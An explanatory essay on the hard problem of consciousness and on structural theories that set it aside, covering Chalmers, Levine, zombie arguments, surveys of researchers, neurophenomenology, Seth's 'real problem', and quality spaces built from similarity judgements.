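# The hard problem of consciousness and structural theories that set it aside

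## What is the hard problem of consciousness?

The hard problem of consciousness is the problem of why and how experience accompanies physical processing. When someone looks at a ripe tomato, light strikes the retina, signals pass to the visual areas of the brain, and the person can then pick the tomato out from the leaves around it and say that it is red. Neuroscientists can trace much of this process. But the person also experiences red, and the account of the retina and brain does not make it obvious why. The philosopher David Chalmers (1995), in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, distinguished this problem from a group of "easy problems" about what minds can do, and the distinction has shaped much of the debate since.

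Some philosophers and scientists look for a solution to the hard problem, and some deny that there is anything to solve. Others take the existence of experience as given and describe its structure, such as the fact that orange seems closer to red than to blue. They then look for the physical basis of that structure. Whether these structural theories answer the original question or a different one depends on exactly what the hard problem is.

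### Experience

The word "consciousness" has several uses. It can mean being awake, as when a doctor reports that a patient has regained consciousness. It can also mean having noticed something and being able to mention it, as when someone is conscious of a noise. The hard problem concerns another sense, usually explained with a phrase from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. A creature is conscious in this sense when there is "something it is like" to be that creature, and one of its mental states is conscious when being in that state feels some way to the creature. There is something it is like to hear a clarinet, smell mothballs or feel an emotion, and the same is true of mental images and conscious thought. A toothache has a cause in the tooth and affects behavior, but it also has a feel. Philosophers call consciousness in this sense phenomenal consciousness, or simply experience, and they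 often use "qualia" for the felt qualities themselves.

Chalmers complained that papers on consciousness tend to open with the mystery of subjective feeling, then offer a theory of something more manageable, such as the ability to report one's mental states, and close by declaring consciousness tractable. To remove the ambiguity that allows this, he proposed keeping "consciousness" for experience and using "awareness" for such abilities.

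### Why the easy problems are easy

Chalmers lists seven easy problems of consciousness. They are to explain how a system discriminates, categorises and reacts to stimuli; how it integrates information; how it can report its mental states; how it accesses its own internal states; how it focuses attention; how it deliberately controls its behaviour; and how waking differs from sleep. People use the word "conscious" in connection with all of these. The problems are not easy in the ordinary sense, and Chalmers guessed that getting the details right would take a century or two of difficult empirical work.

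The easy problems are easy in that researchers know what an answer would look like. Each concerns a function, which for Chalmers is any causal role that a state or process plays in producing behaviour, whether or not it evolved or was designed for that role. Researchers explain a function by specifying a mechanism that performs it. The mechanism may be neural or, more abstractly, computational.

To explain reportability, a cognitive scientist has to find the mechanism that retrieves information about internal states and makes it available for speech. Even after the scientist has described this mechanism in full, someone might ask for more detail about the neurons or about how the mechanism evolved. But a critic who said "I see how the system produces reports about its internal states, but you have not explained reportability" would have misunderstood the word, because reportability is just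 the capacity to produce such reports. The same goes for wakefulness, which on this account amounts to being receptive to the environment and using information from it to direct behaviour.

### The gene comparison

Successful reductive explanations elsewhere in science have the same form. Chalmers's example is the gene. Biologists understood a gene as whatever stores hereditary information and transmits it from one generation to the next, and they then discovered that DNA does this, and how. Someone who accepted this account but objected that it doesn't explain how DNA manages to be a gene would be making a conceptual mistake. To be a gene is to play that role, and the account shows that DNA plays it. Explanations of life (reproduction, adaptation, metabolism) and of learning (changes in behavioural capacities in response to information) work the same way.

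The parallel complaint about experience is "You have explained how the brain discriminates, integrates and reports information, but not how anyone experiences it." It has the same grammatical form as the complaint about DNA, but the speaker does not seem to be misusing a word. A person can understand what "experience of red" means, accept every detail of the visual mechanism, and still wonder why this processing does not go on "in the dark", as Chalmers put it, with no inner feel. The hard problem therefore differs in kind from the easy ones, because it would remain after scientists had explained every related function.

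Chalmers claimed that we cannot say in advance, for any function, that explaining it will automatically explain experience too. He allowed that experience may have a function. Pain, for example, may well do something that nothing else in the organism does. He also allowed that someone working out the mechanism of some function might find the insight that explains experience.

The argument for a hard problem depends on the claim that our concept of experience, unlike our concept of a gene, is not a concept of a role. In *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness*, a reply to 26 commentaries on his original paper, Chalmers conceded that all his arguments take for granted that consciousness exists, in a sense he explicitly distinguishes from functions such as discrimination and report. A philosopher such as Daniel Dennett, who held that the functions are all that needs explaining, will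 therefore reject the arguments at the first step. Chalmers answered that nobody introduces experience as a hypothesis to explain something else, as a physicist might postulate a particle. Experience, he said, is among the things that need explaining from the outset, and anyone who denies this owes an argument. That seems a fair account of where the burden of proof lies, though it leaves open whether someone could meet it.

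### A worked case: the global workspace

The psychologist Bernard Baars's global workspace theory illustrates the distinction. Baars pictured the mind as a host of specialised, nonconscious processors, each handling its own kind of information. A processor shares information with the others by sending it to a central workspace, which works as a communal blackboard that they can all read. According to the theory, a person is conscious of what is on the blackboard.

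Suppose a driver hears a siren. Processors dealing with sound pick it out from the traffic noise, and the information reaches the workspace. Systems for speech, memory and planning movement can then all use it, so the driver can say "there's an ambulance behind us", pull over, and remember it that evening. If the sound had never reached the workspace, it might still have had some local effect, but the driver could not have used it in all these ways. The theory explains how a system makes information widely accessible, integrates it and reports it. It also accounts for a number of contrasts between conscious and unconscious processing. These achievements cover several of the easy problems.

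The driver also experienced a wailing sound. Chalmers was willing to suppose, for the sake of argument, that experience has the same contents as the workspace. But the theory doesn't explain why globally accessible information should come with experience. Even if it were correct in every detail about the flow of information and predicted perfectly which contents people experience, its supporters would still have assumed the connection between access and experience.

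Neurobiological theories face the same problem as psychological ones. Francis Crick and Christof Koch proposed around 1990 that neural oscillations of 35 to 75 hertz in the cerebral cortex are the basis of consciousness, partly because they might bind together information about a single object, such as its colour and shape. Chalmers replied that learning that oscillations bind information cannot explain experience unless we know why binding should give rise to it, and that if we knew this, the oscillations would be a detail. He did not accuse Crick and Koch of failing at their own aim. Koch had told an interviewer in 1992 that it was better to study visual awareness and leave subjective feelings aside for the moment, since they might not have a scientific solution.

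### The explanatory gap

Chalmers did not claim to have discovered the hard problem. He told the science journalist John Horgan, in *How Dave Chalmers Invented the "Hard Problem"*, that in the early 1990s he had begun to separate consciousness from "the straightforward stuff", meaning functions such as perception and self-monitoring, and that at some point it became useful to call the functions easy and consciousness hard. In his reply to the commentaries, he wrote that the label caught on because everyone had known all along what the hard problem was. He described his own contribution as a catchy name, a minor reformulation of familiar points, and a specific approach to dealing with them.

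One of those familiar points came from the philosopher Joseph Levine (1983), who introduced the term "explanatory gap" in *Materialism and Qualia*. Levine compared the statement that heat is the motion of molecules with the statement that pain is the firing of C-fibres. C-fibres are a type of nerve fibre, and in this literature their firing stands in for whatever physical state goes with pain.

Before anyone knew what heat was, people knew it by what it does: it produces sensations of warmth, makes mercury expand in thermometers and causes some gases to rise. Physics and chemistry explain how moving molecules could do these things. Apart from the sensation of warmth itself, which Levine regarded as part of the problem about experience, nothing about heat is left to explain. Identifying pain with C-fibre firing also explains how pain warns of damage and makes us pull away from its source.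 A sharp object excites nerve endings, which excite C-fibres, which set off avoidance. But this does not explain why pain feels the way it does, because nothing about C-fibre firing makes it fit that feeling better than some other. Levine made the same point with colour. Even given complete physical accounts of seeing red and seeing green, we can just as easily imagine either one underlying the experience that in fact goes with red.

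Levine considered the objection that explanation has to stop somewhere. Physicists do not derive the value of the gravitational constant from anything more basic, so perhaps the link between C-fibres and the feel of pain is another brute fact. He replied that brute facts are to be expected in fundamental physics, but consciousness appears only in highly organised physical systems. A brute fact would be odd at the level of brains, where materialists suppose that underlying mechanisms make everything else intelligible. He admitted that he could not fully answer the objection because he had no theory of what it takes to make a phenomenon intelligible. The objection therefore keeps some force, but anyone who relies on it accepts that the explanation is missing and disputes only whether to expect one.

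The gap also makes it hard to tell whether other creatures feel pain. Aliens might behave exactly as we do when in pain but have hydraulic nervous systems, with valves opening where our C-fibres fire. If we understood what it is about C-fibre firing that produces the feeling of pain, we could check whether the valves have it too. Without that understanding, Levine argued, no evidence could decide whether pain is only C-fibre firing or is either C-fibre firing or the opening of valves.

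### Zombies

The best-known illustration of the gap is the philosophical zombie, a physical duplicate of a conscious being that has no experience, so there is nothing it is like to be one. Your zombie twin would have the same brain as you, molecule for molecule. It would wince at a burn, describe the sunset and insist that it was conscious, because the same physical causes would produce the same behaviour.

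Hardly anyone believes that zombies exist, but philosophers use them in an argument against physicalism, the view that everything is ultimately physical. The argument is that we can conceive of a zombie without contradiction, and that whatever we can conceive of in this way is possible. If zombies are possible, then all the physical facts about you could have been the same without your having any experience. So the physical facts do not determine the facts about experience, and physicalism is false.

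Related thought experiments challenge functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in a system. The philosopher Ned Block imagined the population of China organised to match the functional description of a person in pain, and doubted that the nation would be in pain. In the inverted spectrum, two people share a functional description, but apples give one the colour experience that cucumbers give the other. Levine discussed both kinds of case again in *On Leaving Out What It's Like*, as absent and inverted qualia.

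The experiments described in *Zombie Intuitions* give some reason for caution about zombie thought experiments. People's judgements about these creatures shifted depending on whether the description used the word "zombie" or the word "duplicate", apparently because stereotypes of film zombies influenced people even after they had been told to disregard them. Some of the intuition may therefore come from the word, which is a reason not to rely on quick reactions to the story. The finding is a weaker objection to the explanatory gap, because Levine set that out using C-fibres, apples and cucumbers rather than zombies.

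### Three claims to keep apart

Discussions of the hard problem often conflate three claims: that there is an explanatory gap between the physical facts and experience, that the physical facts do not entail the facts about experience, and that physicalism is false. Someone can accept the first claim without the other two. An argument from the first to the third must also show that the explanatory gap implies a failure of entailment, and that this failure makes physicalism false.

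The claim that there is an explanatory gap is about our understanding. Even with all we know about the brain's physical and functional workings, we cannot see why they should come with experience. By itself, this could reflect the current state of neuroscience or some limit on what humans can understand.

The claim about entailment is stronger. It says that even an ideal reasoner with a complete physical description of the world could not deduce from it that anyone has experience. Such a deduction is possible for heat, since anyone who knew where all the molecules were and how they moved could work out that the mercury in a thermometer would rise. Our present inability to make the deduction for experience does not show that it is impossible, so supporters usually appeal to the conceivability of zombies or to a general thesis that accounts of structure and dynamics yield only more structure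 and dynamics.

Concluding that physicalism is false requires another premise, because it is a claim about what exists. Both sides draw on the work of the philosopher Saul Kripke, who argued that a statement such as "heat is the motion of molecules" is necessarily true if it is true at all, even though scientists had to discover it. On this view, there could not have been heat without moving molecules, even if it seems to us that there could. Many physicalists say the same about experience. They hold that pain is a physical state, that this identity has to be discovered, and that zombies are impossible however easily we conceive of them. Chalmers calls this position type-B materialism. Its defenders accept that experience and function are distinct concepts, and therefore that there is a distinct problem, but they hold that a materialist can accommodate it.

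Kripke himself thought this response was unavailable. When we seem to imagine heat without molecular motion, he argued, we are really imagining something else that produces the sensation of heat. We cannot redescribe the case of pain like that, because anything that feels like pain is pain. He concluded that such identities between mind and brain are false. Levine began from the same intuition but did not conclude that materialism is false. In his view, a materialist can maintain that what seems contingent to us is in fact necessary, but the argument still shows that the materialist's identities leave something unexplained that the identity of heat with molecular motion does not. Chalmers does conclude that materialism is false, and thinks that a theory of consciousness must treat experience as a basic feature of the world.

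The hard problem requires only the claim about explanation, so a committed physicalist can regard it as real and even unsolvable.

### How many accept that there is a hard problem?

A large poll of philosophers who publish in English, conducted in the autumn of 2020, supports this. Of the roughly 1,000 who answered a question about whether there is a hard problem of consciousness, 62 per cent accepted or leaned towards "yes" and 30 per cent "no". In the same poll, 52 per cent favoured physicalism about the mind and 32 per cent rejected it. Not everyone answered both questions, but the figures suggest that many physicalists think the problem is real. On zombies, the most popular answer, with 37 per cent, was that they are conceivable but not possible, which is what a type-B materialist would say. Another 24 per cent thought them possible and 16 per cent inconceivable. Only 23 per cent of the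 philosophers invited took part, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the general picture.

Opinion among consciousness researchers looks similar. Francken, Beerendonk and colleagues (2022), in *An academic survey on theoretical foundations, common assumptions and the current state*, polled 166 researchers who attended the field's main annual conference in 2018 or 2019. When asked whether a full explanation of all functional and behavioural properties would still leave out something about consciousness, 67.5 per cent answered "definitely" or "probably" yes. But 67.3 per cent also thought that a complete biophysical explanation of consciousness is possible, so at least about a third of the sample said yes to both.

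Francken and colleagues warned against reading too much into the answers, because respondents could have taken the question about functions differently, for instance to be about whether consciousness has a function at all. Only 34 per cent thought zombies were possible, but that question was about what is possible under the actual laws of physics. Someone could think zombies are impossible under those laws but possible in a broader sense.

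More recent data address the matter only indirectly. For *A survey of views about infant consciousness*, Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers (2026) questioned 247 people at two conferences in 2025. They asked which theories of consciousness respondents found most promising, allowing more than one choice, but not whether there is a hard problem. Global workspace theory came first with 39 per cent. Illusionist theories, on which experience as philosophers usually conceive of it is an illusion, drew 14 per cent, and dualist theories, on which experience is something over and above the physical, drew 7 per cent. Supporters of global workspace theory do not necessarily think the hard problem is solved or unreal, since one can find the theory the best available account of access and report while agreeing with Chalmers about what it leaves unexplained.

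## What does it mean to set the hard problem aside?

Setting the hard problem aside means leaving open why physical processing comes with experience and working on some other question about consciousness. Researchers have done this for different reasons. Some hope to come back to the problem later, some think a theory has to start from experience rather than arrive at it, and some expect the problem to fade as the science advances. They also differ in how much of experience they consider.

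### Five strategies

In the paper that set out the hard problem, Chalmers sorted the scientific work of the time by how it dealt with experience. He found five strategies and complained that researchers too rarely made clear which one they were following.

The simplest way to set the hard problem aside is to explain something else. A researcher may judge that experience is too difficult for now, or that it lies outside science, and study reportability or the self-concept instead. Koch, for example, planned to study visual awareness and leave feelings for later. Chalmers thought such work was valuable in itself but unambitious as research on consciousness, and he noted that people sometimes misread it.

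Another strategy is to deny that any further phenomenon called experience remains to be explained once we have accounted for access and report. Some proponents argue that nothing can be real unless outsiders can verify it. Others accept that experience exists but equate it with something like the capacity to discriminate and report, which Chalmers regarded as another way of denying the phenomenon.

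Some researchers claim to explain experience in full. They describe a model of how the brain processes information and introduce experience somewhere along the way. Chalmers found that they usually passed over this decisive step quickly, and that it looked "something like magic".

The remaining two strategies are about experience itself. One aims to explain its structure, and the other aims to isolate its substrate, the brain processes it arises from. Chalmers considered the search for a substrate reasonable but incomplete, since a full theory would also explain why and how those processes give rise to experience.

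Denying that experience exists and claiming to explain it are both answers to the hard problem, whether or not they succeed. The other strategies set the problem aside. A researcher who explains something other than experience can ignore it, but one who studies the structure or substrate of experience has to include experience in the data.

Chalmers called the structural strategy "plausible but limited". Someone who knows which differences in light the visual system registers can arguably work out which colour experiences resemble one another, and can recover the geometry of the visual field in a similar way. But this only establishes how the colour experiences of a creature with this visual system would be related if it had them. It doesn't establish that the creature has any, or explain why experience exists in the first place.

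### Experience as a basic feature of the world

Chalmers himself also gave up on deriving experience from the physical, but he saw this as a starting point for a theory of consciousness. He considered proposals that chaotic dynamics, quantum mechanics or undiscovered neurophysiology might supply a missing ingredient, but each left open why that process should come with experience, just as neural oscillations did. He concluded that the explanation had to take another form, and he found a model for it in the history of physics.

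In the nineteenth century, physicists could not explain electromagnetic phenomena by the mechanical processes they already recognised, so Maxwell and others added electromagnetic charge and forces to the basic components of physical theory. Physicists explain a great deal with the laws that connect charge to everything else, but they do not explain charge itself in terms of anything simpler. Chalmers proposed treating experience as another basic component, alongside mass, charge and space-time. A theory of consciousness would consist of psychophysical laws, which specify what experiences go with what physical processes. These laws would supplement physics without interfering with it, since physical laws already seem to form a closed system. He suggested calling this view "naturalistic dualism".

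Such a theory assumes that experience exists, and Chalmers admitted that in one sense it does not explain why. He pointed out that physics does not explain why matter exists either, and nobody counts this against theories of matter. The comparison is fair up to a point, but Levine objected that a brute fact seems out of place at the level of brains, and a law connecting experience directly with something as intricate as the visual cortex would be such a fact. Chalmers expected the basic laws to be as simple as those of physics, so he needed a link between the physical and experience that did not depend on the details of brains. He acknowledged that the principles he was most confident of are not of that kind.

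A physicalist can adopt much of this programme. Type-B materialists also have to take the links between brain and experience as given in their explanations. Chalmers observed that their theory of consciousness would have much the same explanatory structure as his. They would disagree with him about whether the links are laws or identities, but much research can go ahead without settling that.

The evidence for such links is thin, because nobody can directly observe another person's experience. Researchers can draw on their own experience and other people's reports, and they can compare theories for simplicity and for fit with the rest of science. Chalmers accepted that some questions might still stay undecided.

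### From three axes to three dimensions

The principle of structural coherence is the part of this programme that matters most for structural theories. Chalmers gave "awareness" a narrower meaning here than before. Information is in awareness when it is directly available for controlling behaviour in a widespread way and, in creatures with language, for report. According to the principle, the structure of experience matches the structure of awareness, so if two experiences differ, the available information differs too. For example, if one patch of colour appears to the left of another, the person can report this, so the brain must represent it. Similarly, a more intense emotion has a greater effect on later processing.

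Colour shows how the principle supports an explanation. We need hue, saturation and brightness to specify a shade, so the space of colour experiences has three dimensions. The visual system also analyses light along three axes, roughly red against green, yellow against blue, and light against dark. These axes can describe the same space in different coordinates. Hue corresponds to a direction in the plane of the two colour axes, and saturation to the distance from its centre, just as a sailor can give a ship's position by bearing and distance instead of two map coordinates.

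The explanation starts from the physiology, which entails that later stages of processing receive signals that vary in three independent ways. Those stages use the signals to guide behaviour and report, so the colour information in awareness also has three dimensions. These steps concern only functions, and ordinary cognitive science can handle them. Structural coherence is the further premise that experience has the same structure as awareness, and it follows that colour experience is three-dimensional. By the same reasoning, a person whose visual system analysed light along only two axes would have two-dimensional colour experience.

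Chalmers called this an indirect explanation, because the physical facts explain only the structure of awareness and the principle is needed to extend the explanation to experience. The principle is not a logical truth, since we can imagine the same processing without any experience. He regarded it as a familiar regularity that almost everybody relies on, often without stating it. He thought it could even help with other species, and that by studying the structure of awareness in bats we might indirectly learn something about what it is like to be one.

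The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Hard Problem of Consciousness* lists explaining the structure of consciousness among the easy problems, along with explaining its function and dynamics. This is right for the structure of awareness, which the usual methods can explain on their own. But explaining the structure of experience also requires the coherence principle, which nobody has derived from physical facts. Such an explanation therefore goes beyond the easy problems, but only by assuming the kind of link that a solution to the hard problem would have to explain.

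Chalmers thought that structure constrains experience but is not all there is to it, because no structural description seems to capture what seeing red is like. The evidence for the principle that experience and awareness share a structure is also limited, because researchers learn about other people's experience mainly from reports. They would tend to miss any experience whose structure people could not report, and the match between experience and awareness would then look closer than it is.

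If the principle holds, whatever mechanism makes information available for global control will be a correlate of experience, which connects the study of structure with the search for a substrate. Chalmers therefore read Crick and Koch's oscillations and Baars's workspace as hypotheses about how the brain achieves awareness.

### The double-aspect view of information

Chalmers did not think that structural coherence could be a basic law, because global control is complicated and high-level. He suggested that a basic law might instead concern information. He defined an information space as a set of states together with the relations of difference between them. A physical system embodies such a space when differences between its states have effects further along some causal pathway. A doorbell button can be pressed to many depths, but the bell responds only to whether the circuit is closed,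 so on that pathway the button has only two states. Colour processing embodies a far richer space, and colour experience has the same abstract structure.

Chalmers conjectured that information, or at least some of it, has both a physical aspect and an experiential one. This would explain why the structures of awareness and experience match, because they would be two aspects of a single information space. He called the conjecture extremely speculative and more of an idea than a theory. It leaves open which information has an experiential aspect. If all of it does, even a thermostat might have some very simple experience.

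### Crick and Koch's postponement

Other researchers have set the hard problem aside without proposing any laws of experience. Crick and Koch (2003) wrote that it appeared "fruitless to approach this problem head-on". They proposed looking first for neural correlates, the smallest sets of neuronal events that give rise to specific aspects of what someone consciously perceives. They hoped the problem of qualia would become clearer once scientists could explain these events causally.

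Crick and Koch assumed that experience exists and that particular neural events give rise to its particular aspects. They wanted to explain which events do so. After brain damage, some patients lose the perception of colour, and others lose the perception of motion or the ability to recognise faces, while most of their experience stays intact. Crick and Koch took such cases to show that each aspect depends on a small group of neurons that responds to it explicitly, though they thought that activity in such a group was not sufficient for experience. They concentrated on vision and left emotion and self-consciousness for later. They also wanted experiments on monkeys and humans to run in parallel, because researchers can record from single neurons in a macaque but only humans can describe what they see.

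Eleven years after his interview, Koch and Crick were postponing the problem with some hope of returning to it. But this is only a hope, because Chalmers's objection to their oscillation theory would apply to any other neural correlate.

They held that a person cannot convey exactly what red is like for her, but can convey whether two shades look the same or different. Sameness and difference are relations between experiences, and a structural description consists of such relations.

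### Varela's neurophenomenology

In *Neurophenomenology* (1996), the neuroscientist Francisco Varela agreed with Chalmers that experience is irreducible. But he argued that neither piecemeal correlates nor purely theoretical principles would help much at that stage, because scientists had no disciplined way of examining experience. He turned for a method to phenomenology, the philosophical tradition founded by Edmund Husserl that studies experience as people live through it.

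A trained observer first suspends her habitual beliefs about the experience, including her expectations of what she will find. She then attends to it closely and varies it in imagination to see which features stay constant. She describes these features, which Varela called invariants, in words, sketches or formulae that other people can check. This takes sustained practice, which he compared to learning an instrument or a language.

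Psychologists had tried something similar around 1900, when introspectionist laboratories asked people to report on their own minds. The laboratories could not agree on questions such as whether visual imagery plays a role in solving problems. Varela put much of the blame on experimenters who told their subjects what to look for, so that theory increasingly shaped the reports. He wanted observers to avoid this by suspending their expectations.

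Varela's working hypothesis was that descriptions of the structure of experience and their counterparts in cognitive science constrain each other. The experience of the present moment is an example. In Husserl's analysis, the present has three parts: what is happening now, what has just happened and still lingers, and what is about to come. Someone listening to a melody hears each note as following from the last and leading to the next. A timeline of points without duration does not fit this description. Neuroscientists had concluded that the neural activity behind a cognitive event needs a certain minimum time to emerge, and Varela linked this to synchronised firing across widely separated parts of the brain. The neural account suggests how the experienced present could have duration. Researchers can in turn use Husserl's description to judge the neural account, because a proposal about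 synchrony should help them understand how people experience duration.

Varela thought that structural coherence was correct but "fatally incomplete", partly because Chalmers had offered no method for exploring the structure of experience. This is a good objection, because the colour example works only as a result of more than a century of psychologists mapping colour, and few other kinds of experience have such a ready description. Varela was more critical of the double-aspect view of information, and wrote that he was "dumbfounded" that Chalmers had revived an old idea from cybernetics.

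Varela's method relies on trained observers, and he accepted that practice changes experience. A critic may therefore wonder whether these observers are describing ordinary experience or something their training produced. Varela answered that there is no fixed standard of normal experience for training to distort. Even if he is right, what trained observers find may not hold for everyone else. He also said that his case studies illustrated his proposal but did not prove it.

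*Neurophenomenology, an Ongoing Practice of/in Consciousness* (2012) emphasises that Varela offered a remedy for the hard problem, not a theory that solves it. Like Chalmers, he treated experience as basic, but he wanted no new laws to go with it. He hoped to explain how experience and brain activity fit together, and he saw the difficulty as practical, since it is hard to train observers and to persuade scientists to change their habits.

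### Seth's "real problem"

The neuroscientist Anil Seth places what he calls the "real problem" of consciousness between the easy problems and the hard one. In a 2021 talk, covered in Technology Networks' *Beast Machines and Hallucination Networks*, he defined it as the problem of how mechanisms in the brain and body can explain, predict and control properties of consciousness. These are properties of experience, not only of behaviour or report. In an essay he introduced on his blog, NeuroBanter, in *The real problem* (2016), Seth wrote that scientists can make progress on the material basis of consciousness without explaining why it exists at all.

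Anil Seth divides the study of consciousness into three parts: how conscious someone is, what they are conscious of, and the experience of being a self. In *Anil Seth on the Hard Problem of Consciousness* (2024), an interview with Tony Sobrado, he illustrated the first part with general anaesthesia. So much changes in a patient's brain and body under anaesthesia that a correlation between any one change and the loss of consciousness tells us little. Seth therefore begins with features that every conscious experience seems to share. Following the neuroscientists Gerald Edelman and Giulio Tononi, he suggests that each experience is unified and also informative, in that it is one of a vast number of possible experiences. If so, brain activity should be unified and informative in conscious states, and perhaps not in unconscious ones. Defining both properties mathematically gives researchers a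 reason to expect one kind of brain activity rather than another.

Seth favours predictive processing as an account of the contents of consciousness. On this view, the brain predicts the causes of its sensory signals and corrects its predictions as signals arrive. He thinks this might explain why an experience of redness differs from an experience of pain, though not why anything is conscious. He sees the self as a further set of perceptual experiences, based on predictions that help regulate the body. Experimenters can study it by altering the sensory feedback people get from their bodies and seeing how this changes their sense that their bodies are their own.

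Seth assumes little about the ultimate nature of experience. He avoids saying that the brain causes consciousness, because that wording suggests they are two separate things. He regards his work as compatible with several views, including one on which the mental and the physical are aspects of a single reality. He hopes that as explanations accumulate, the hard problem will seem less mysterious and people will eventually stop asking about it. He thinks it may dissolve, as he believes the mystery of life did. Crick and Koch, by contrast, hoped that their research would shed light on the problem.

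A theory could explain every difference between experiences, such as the difference between redness and pain, while taking for granted that there is something it is like to have each one. Much of Seth's real problem therefore takes experience for granted in the same way as the structural strategy that Chalmers described in 1995. Seth and Chalmers disagree mainly about what will remain unexplained if that strategy succeeds.

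### Structural and structuralist approaches

None of these programmes requires the view that experience is nothing but structure. In *Towards a structural turn in consciousness science*, Johannes Kleiner (2024) argued that people often confuse structural approaches with structuralist ones. A mathematical structure is a set of elements with relations or functions on them, such as a set of colours with a number for each pair that measures how different they seem. A structural approach uses such structures to describe experience. A structuralist approach also assumes that each element has a unique place in the structure, so that the relations alone are enough to identify it.

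Kleiner made this difference precise by asking whether one can rearrange the elements without changing any relation. Suppose that three colours all seem equally different from one another. Swapping any two of them changes none of the distances, so we cannot use the distances to identify the colours. Now suppose that colours A and B differ by 1, B and C by 2, and A and C by 3. Every rearrangement would change some distance, so we can identify each colour by its distances from the others. On Kleiner's definition, structuralism is true of a domain exactly when the only rearrangement that preserves all the relations is the one that moves nothing. Most of the mathematical spaces that scientists use do not meet this condition. For instance, rotating a flat plane about any of its points preserves all the distances on it.

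The test concerns rearrangements within one domain, so a structure might pass it and still be shared by experiences in another domain. Chalmers (2012), in *Phenomenal Structuralism*, considered a simplified model in which a visual experience assigns three colour coordinates to each position in the visual field. It seems possible that some experience of sounds spread over a two-dimensional field could have exactly the same structure. A thoroughgoing structuralist has to deny this and hold that any difference between seeing and hearing is ultimately structural.

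Structural approaches require no such commitment, so a physicalist, a dualist or an idealist can use them. Kleiner argued that if experiences have private or intrinsic qualities that no relation captures, the only consequence is that some rearrangements will preserve the structure. By contrast, structuralists who hold that structure is all there is to experience must deny that intrinsic qualities exist, and those who hold that structure is all we can know of experience must deny that we can know about such qualities.

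*Structuralism in the Science of Consciousness*, by the philosophers Andrew Lee and Sascha Benjamin Fink, uses "structuralism" more broadly, for any approach whose central aim is to investigate the structures of experience. It distinguishes ontic structuralists, who think structure is all there is to consciousness, from methodological structuralists, who think scientific methods give us knowledge only of its structural features. Lee and Fink add that someone could reject both claims and still regard structure as the proper aim of the science.

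Ontic structuralism offers an answer to the hard problem rather than setting it aside. Chalmers argued that physical accounts can explain structure and function but that experience involves something more. If experience involves nothing more than structure, his argument loses its main premise. Critics who believe in intrinsic qualities will probably see this answer as another way of denying the phenomenon.

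Chalmers rejects the ontic claim and sees little reason to say that we can know only the structure of experience. Physical things may have some intrinsic nature that we can never know, but people who have seen red plausibly do know what it is like. In a note he added in 2022, he expressed sympathy for a more modest position, that the science of consciousness should focus on structure even if there are other qualities that we can know. Someone who has never seen colour can still understand much of the science of colour experience, and humans can study the senses of other animals in the same way.

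In a 2023 talk in Berlin, Chalmers proposed what he called weak methodological structuralism, which, as Kleiner quotes it, places "structural phenomenal properties at the core of the science of consciousness". Despite the name, this is closer to the last option that Lee and Fink mention than to their methodological structuralism, because it sets no limit on what science can find out. Chalmers had already explained in the 2022 note that scientists could study nonstructural qualities too, for example by theorising about the neural correlates of the redness of red.

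## What is the structure of an experience, and how is it measured?

The structure of an experience is its relations to other experiences and the relations among its own parts. For example, seeing orange is more like seeing red than like seeing blue, and what someone sees on her left is part of the whole scene in front of her. Researchers have tried to describe these relations mathematically since at least 1860, and they usually measure them by asking people to compare things.

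Kleiner sees an advantage in this over ordinary verbal report. If someone says she saw red, we don't learn which shade it was or what else she saw. A hiker with a map can work out where she is from the angles between three landmarks, because the map supplies the other information she needs. In the same way, a good map of colour experience might let researchers work out what a person is experiencing from a few simple answers. Kleiner admits that exactly how to do this is still an open question.

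### Metrics and quality spaces

Besides its elements and the relations or functions on them, a mathematical structure usually has axioms, which are conditions that the relations or functions have to meet. A metric is a structure of this kind. It has a set of points and a function d that gives a number, the distance, for every pair of points. The function has to meet three axioms:

- d(x, y) is never negative, and it is zero only when x and y are the same point.
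- d(x, y) = d(y, x), so the distance is the same in both directions.
- d(x, y) ≤ d(x, z) + d(z, y), so a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. Mathematicians call this the triangle inequality.

Straight-line distances between towns meet all three. Cycling times may not, because it can take longer to ride uphill than back down.

In a quality space, each point is an experienced quality, and the distance between two points represents how different the qualities seem. The distance is zero only if they feel exactly the same. In the three-dimensional space of colours, the hues form a ring. Pitches run from low to high, but two notes an octave apart also sound alike in a way that notes slightly closer together do not. The psychologist Roger Shepard therefore represented pitch as a helix, which places each note directly above the one an octave below. In the visual field,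 the points are experienced places, and the relations include distance, direction and whether one region is part of another.

### Building a space from what people can tell apart

Kleiner credits the philosophers Austen Clark and David Rosenthal with pioneering the use of such spaces in consciousness science in the early 1990s. Both built the spaces from people's ability to tell stimuli apart.

Clark could not assume that samples that match always produce the same quality. Suppose three green paint samples, A, B and C, differ very slightly. A person can't tell A from B, or B from C, but she can tell A from C. If matching samples always produced the same quality, A and C would produce the same one, and she could not tell them apart. Clark used a solution from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, on which two samples produce the same quality only if they match exactly the same samples. C matches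 B but not A, so A and B produce different qualities even though nobody can tell them apart side by side. Clark then arranged the qualities by relative similarity, using people's judgements of which of two samples looks more like a third. He assigned the distances last, as a convenient summary of these judgements.

Rosenthal based the distance between two stimuli on the number of just noticeable differences between them, the smallest differences a creature can detect. In his view, mental qualities are whatever enables the creature to discriminate the stimuli, so the relations among the qualities must correspond to the relations among the stimuli. Rosenthal also held that people can discriminate stimuli unconsciously, and therefore that mental qualities can occur without experience. He needed a separate theory of when they are conscious, because even a complete quality space of this kind would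 leave open whether the creature experiences anything.

### Building a space from similarity ratings

In multidimensional scaling, participants see many pairs of stimuli and rate numerically how different the two in each pair seem. A computer assigns each stimulus a point and moves the points around until the distances between them fit the ratings as closely as possible. Researchers try this with different numbers of dimensions and usually keep the smallest number that gives a good fit. In the early 1960s, Shepard showed that the rank order of the ratings is often enough to recover the layout. When he applied his method to existing ratings of 14 colours, the points fell roughly on a circle.

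A small invented example shows what such data contain. Suppose someone rates the differences between four hues as follows, with 0 for no difference.

| | Red | Yellow | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Red** | 0 | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| **Yellow** | 5 | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| **Green** | 8 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| **Blue** | 7 | 9 | 6 | 0 |

These numbers form a metric. For instance, the distance from yellow to blue through green is 4 + 6 = 10, which is more than the direct distance of 9. The two largest numbers belong to red–green and yellow–blue, so it makes sense to put the hues in a ring in the order red, yellow, green, blue, with those pairs opposite each other.

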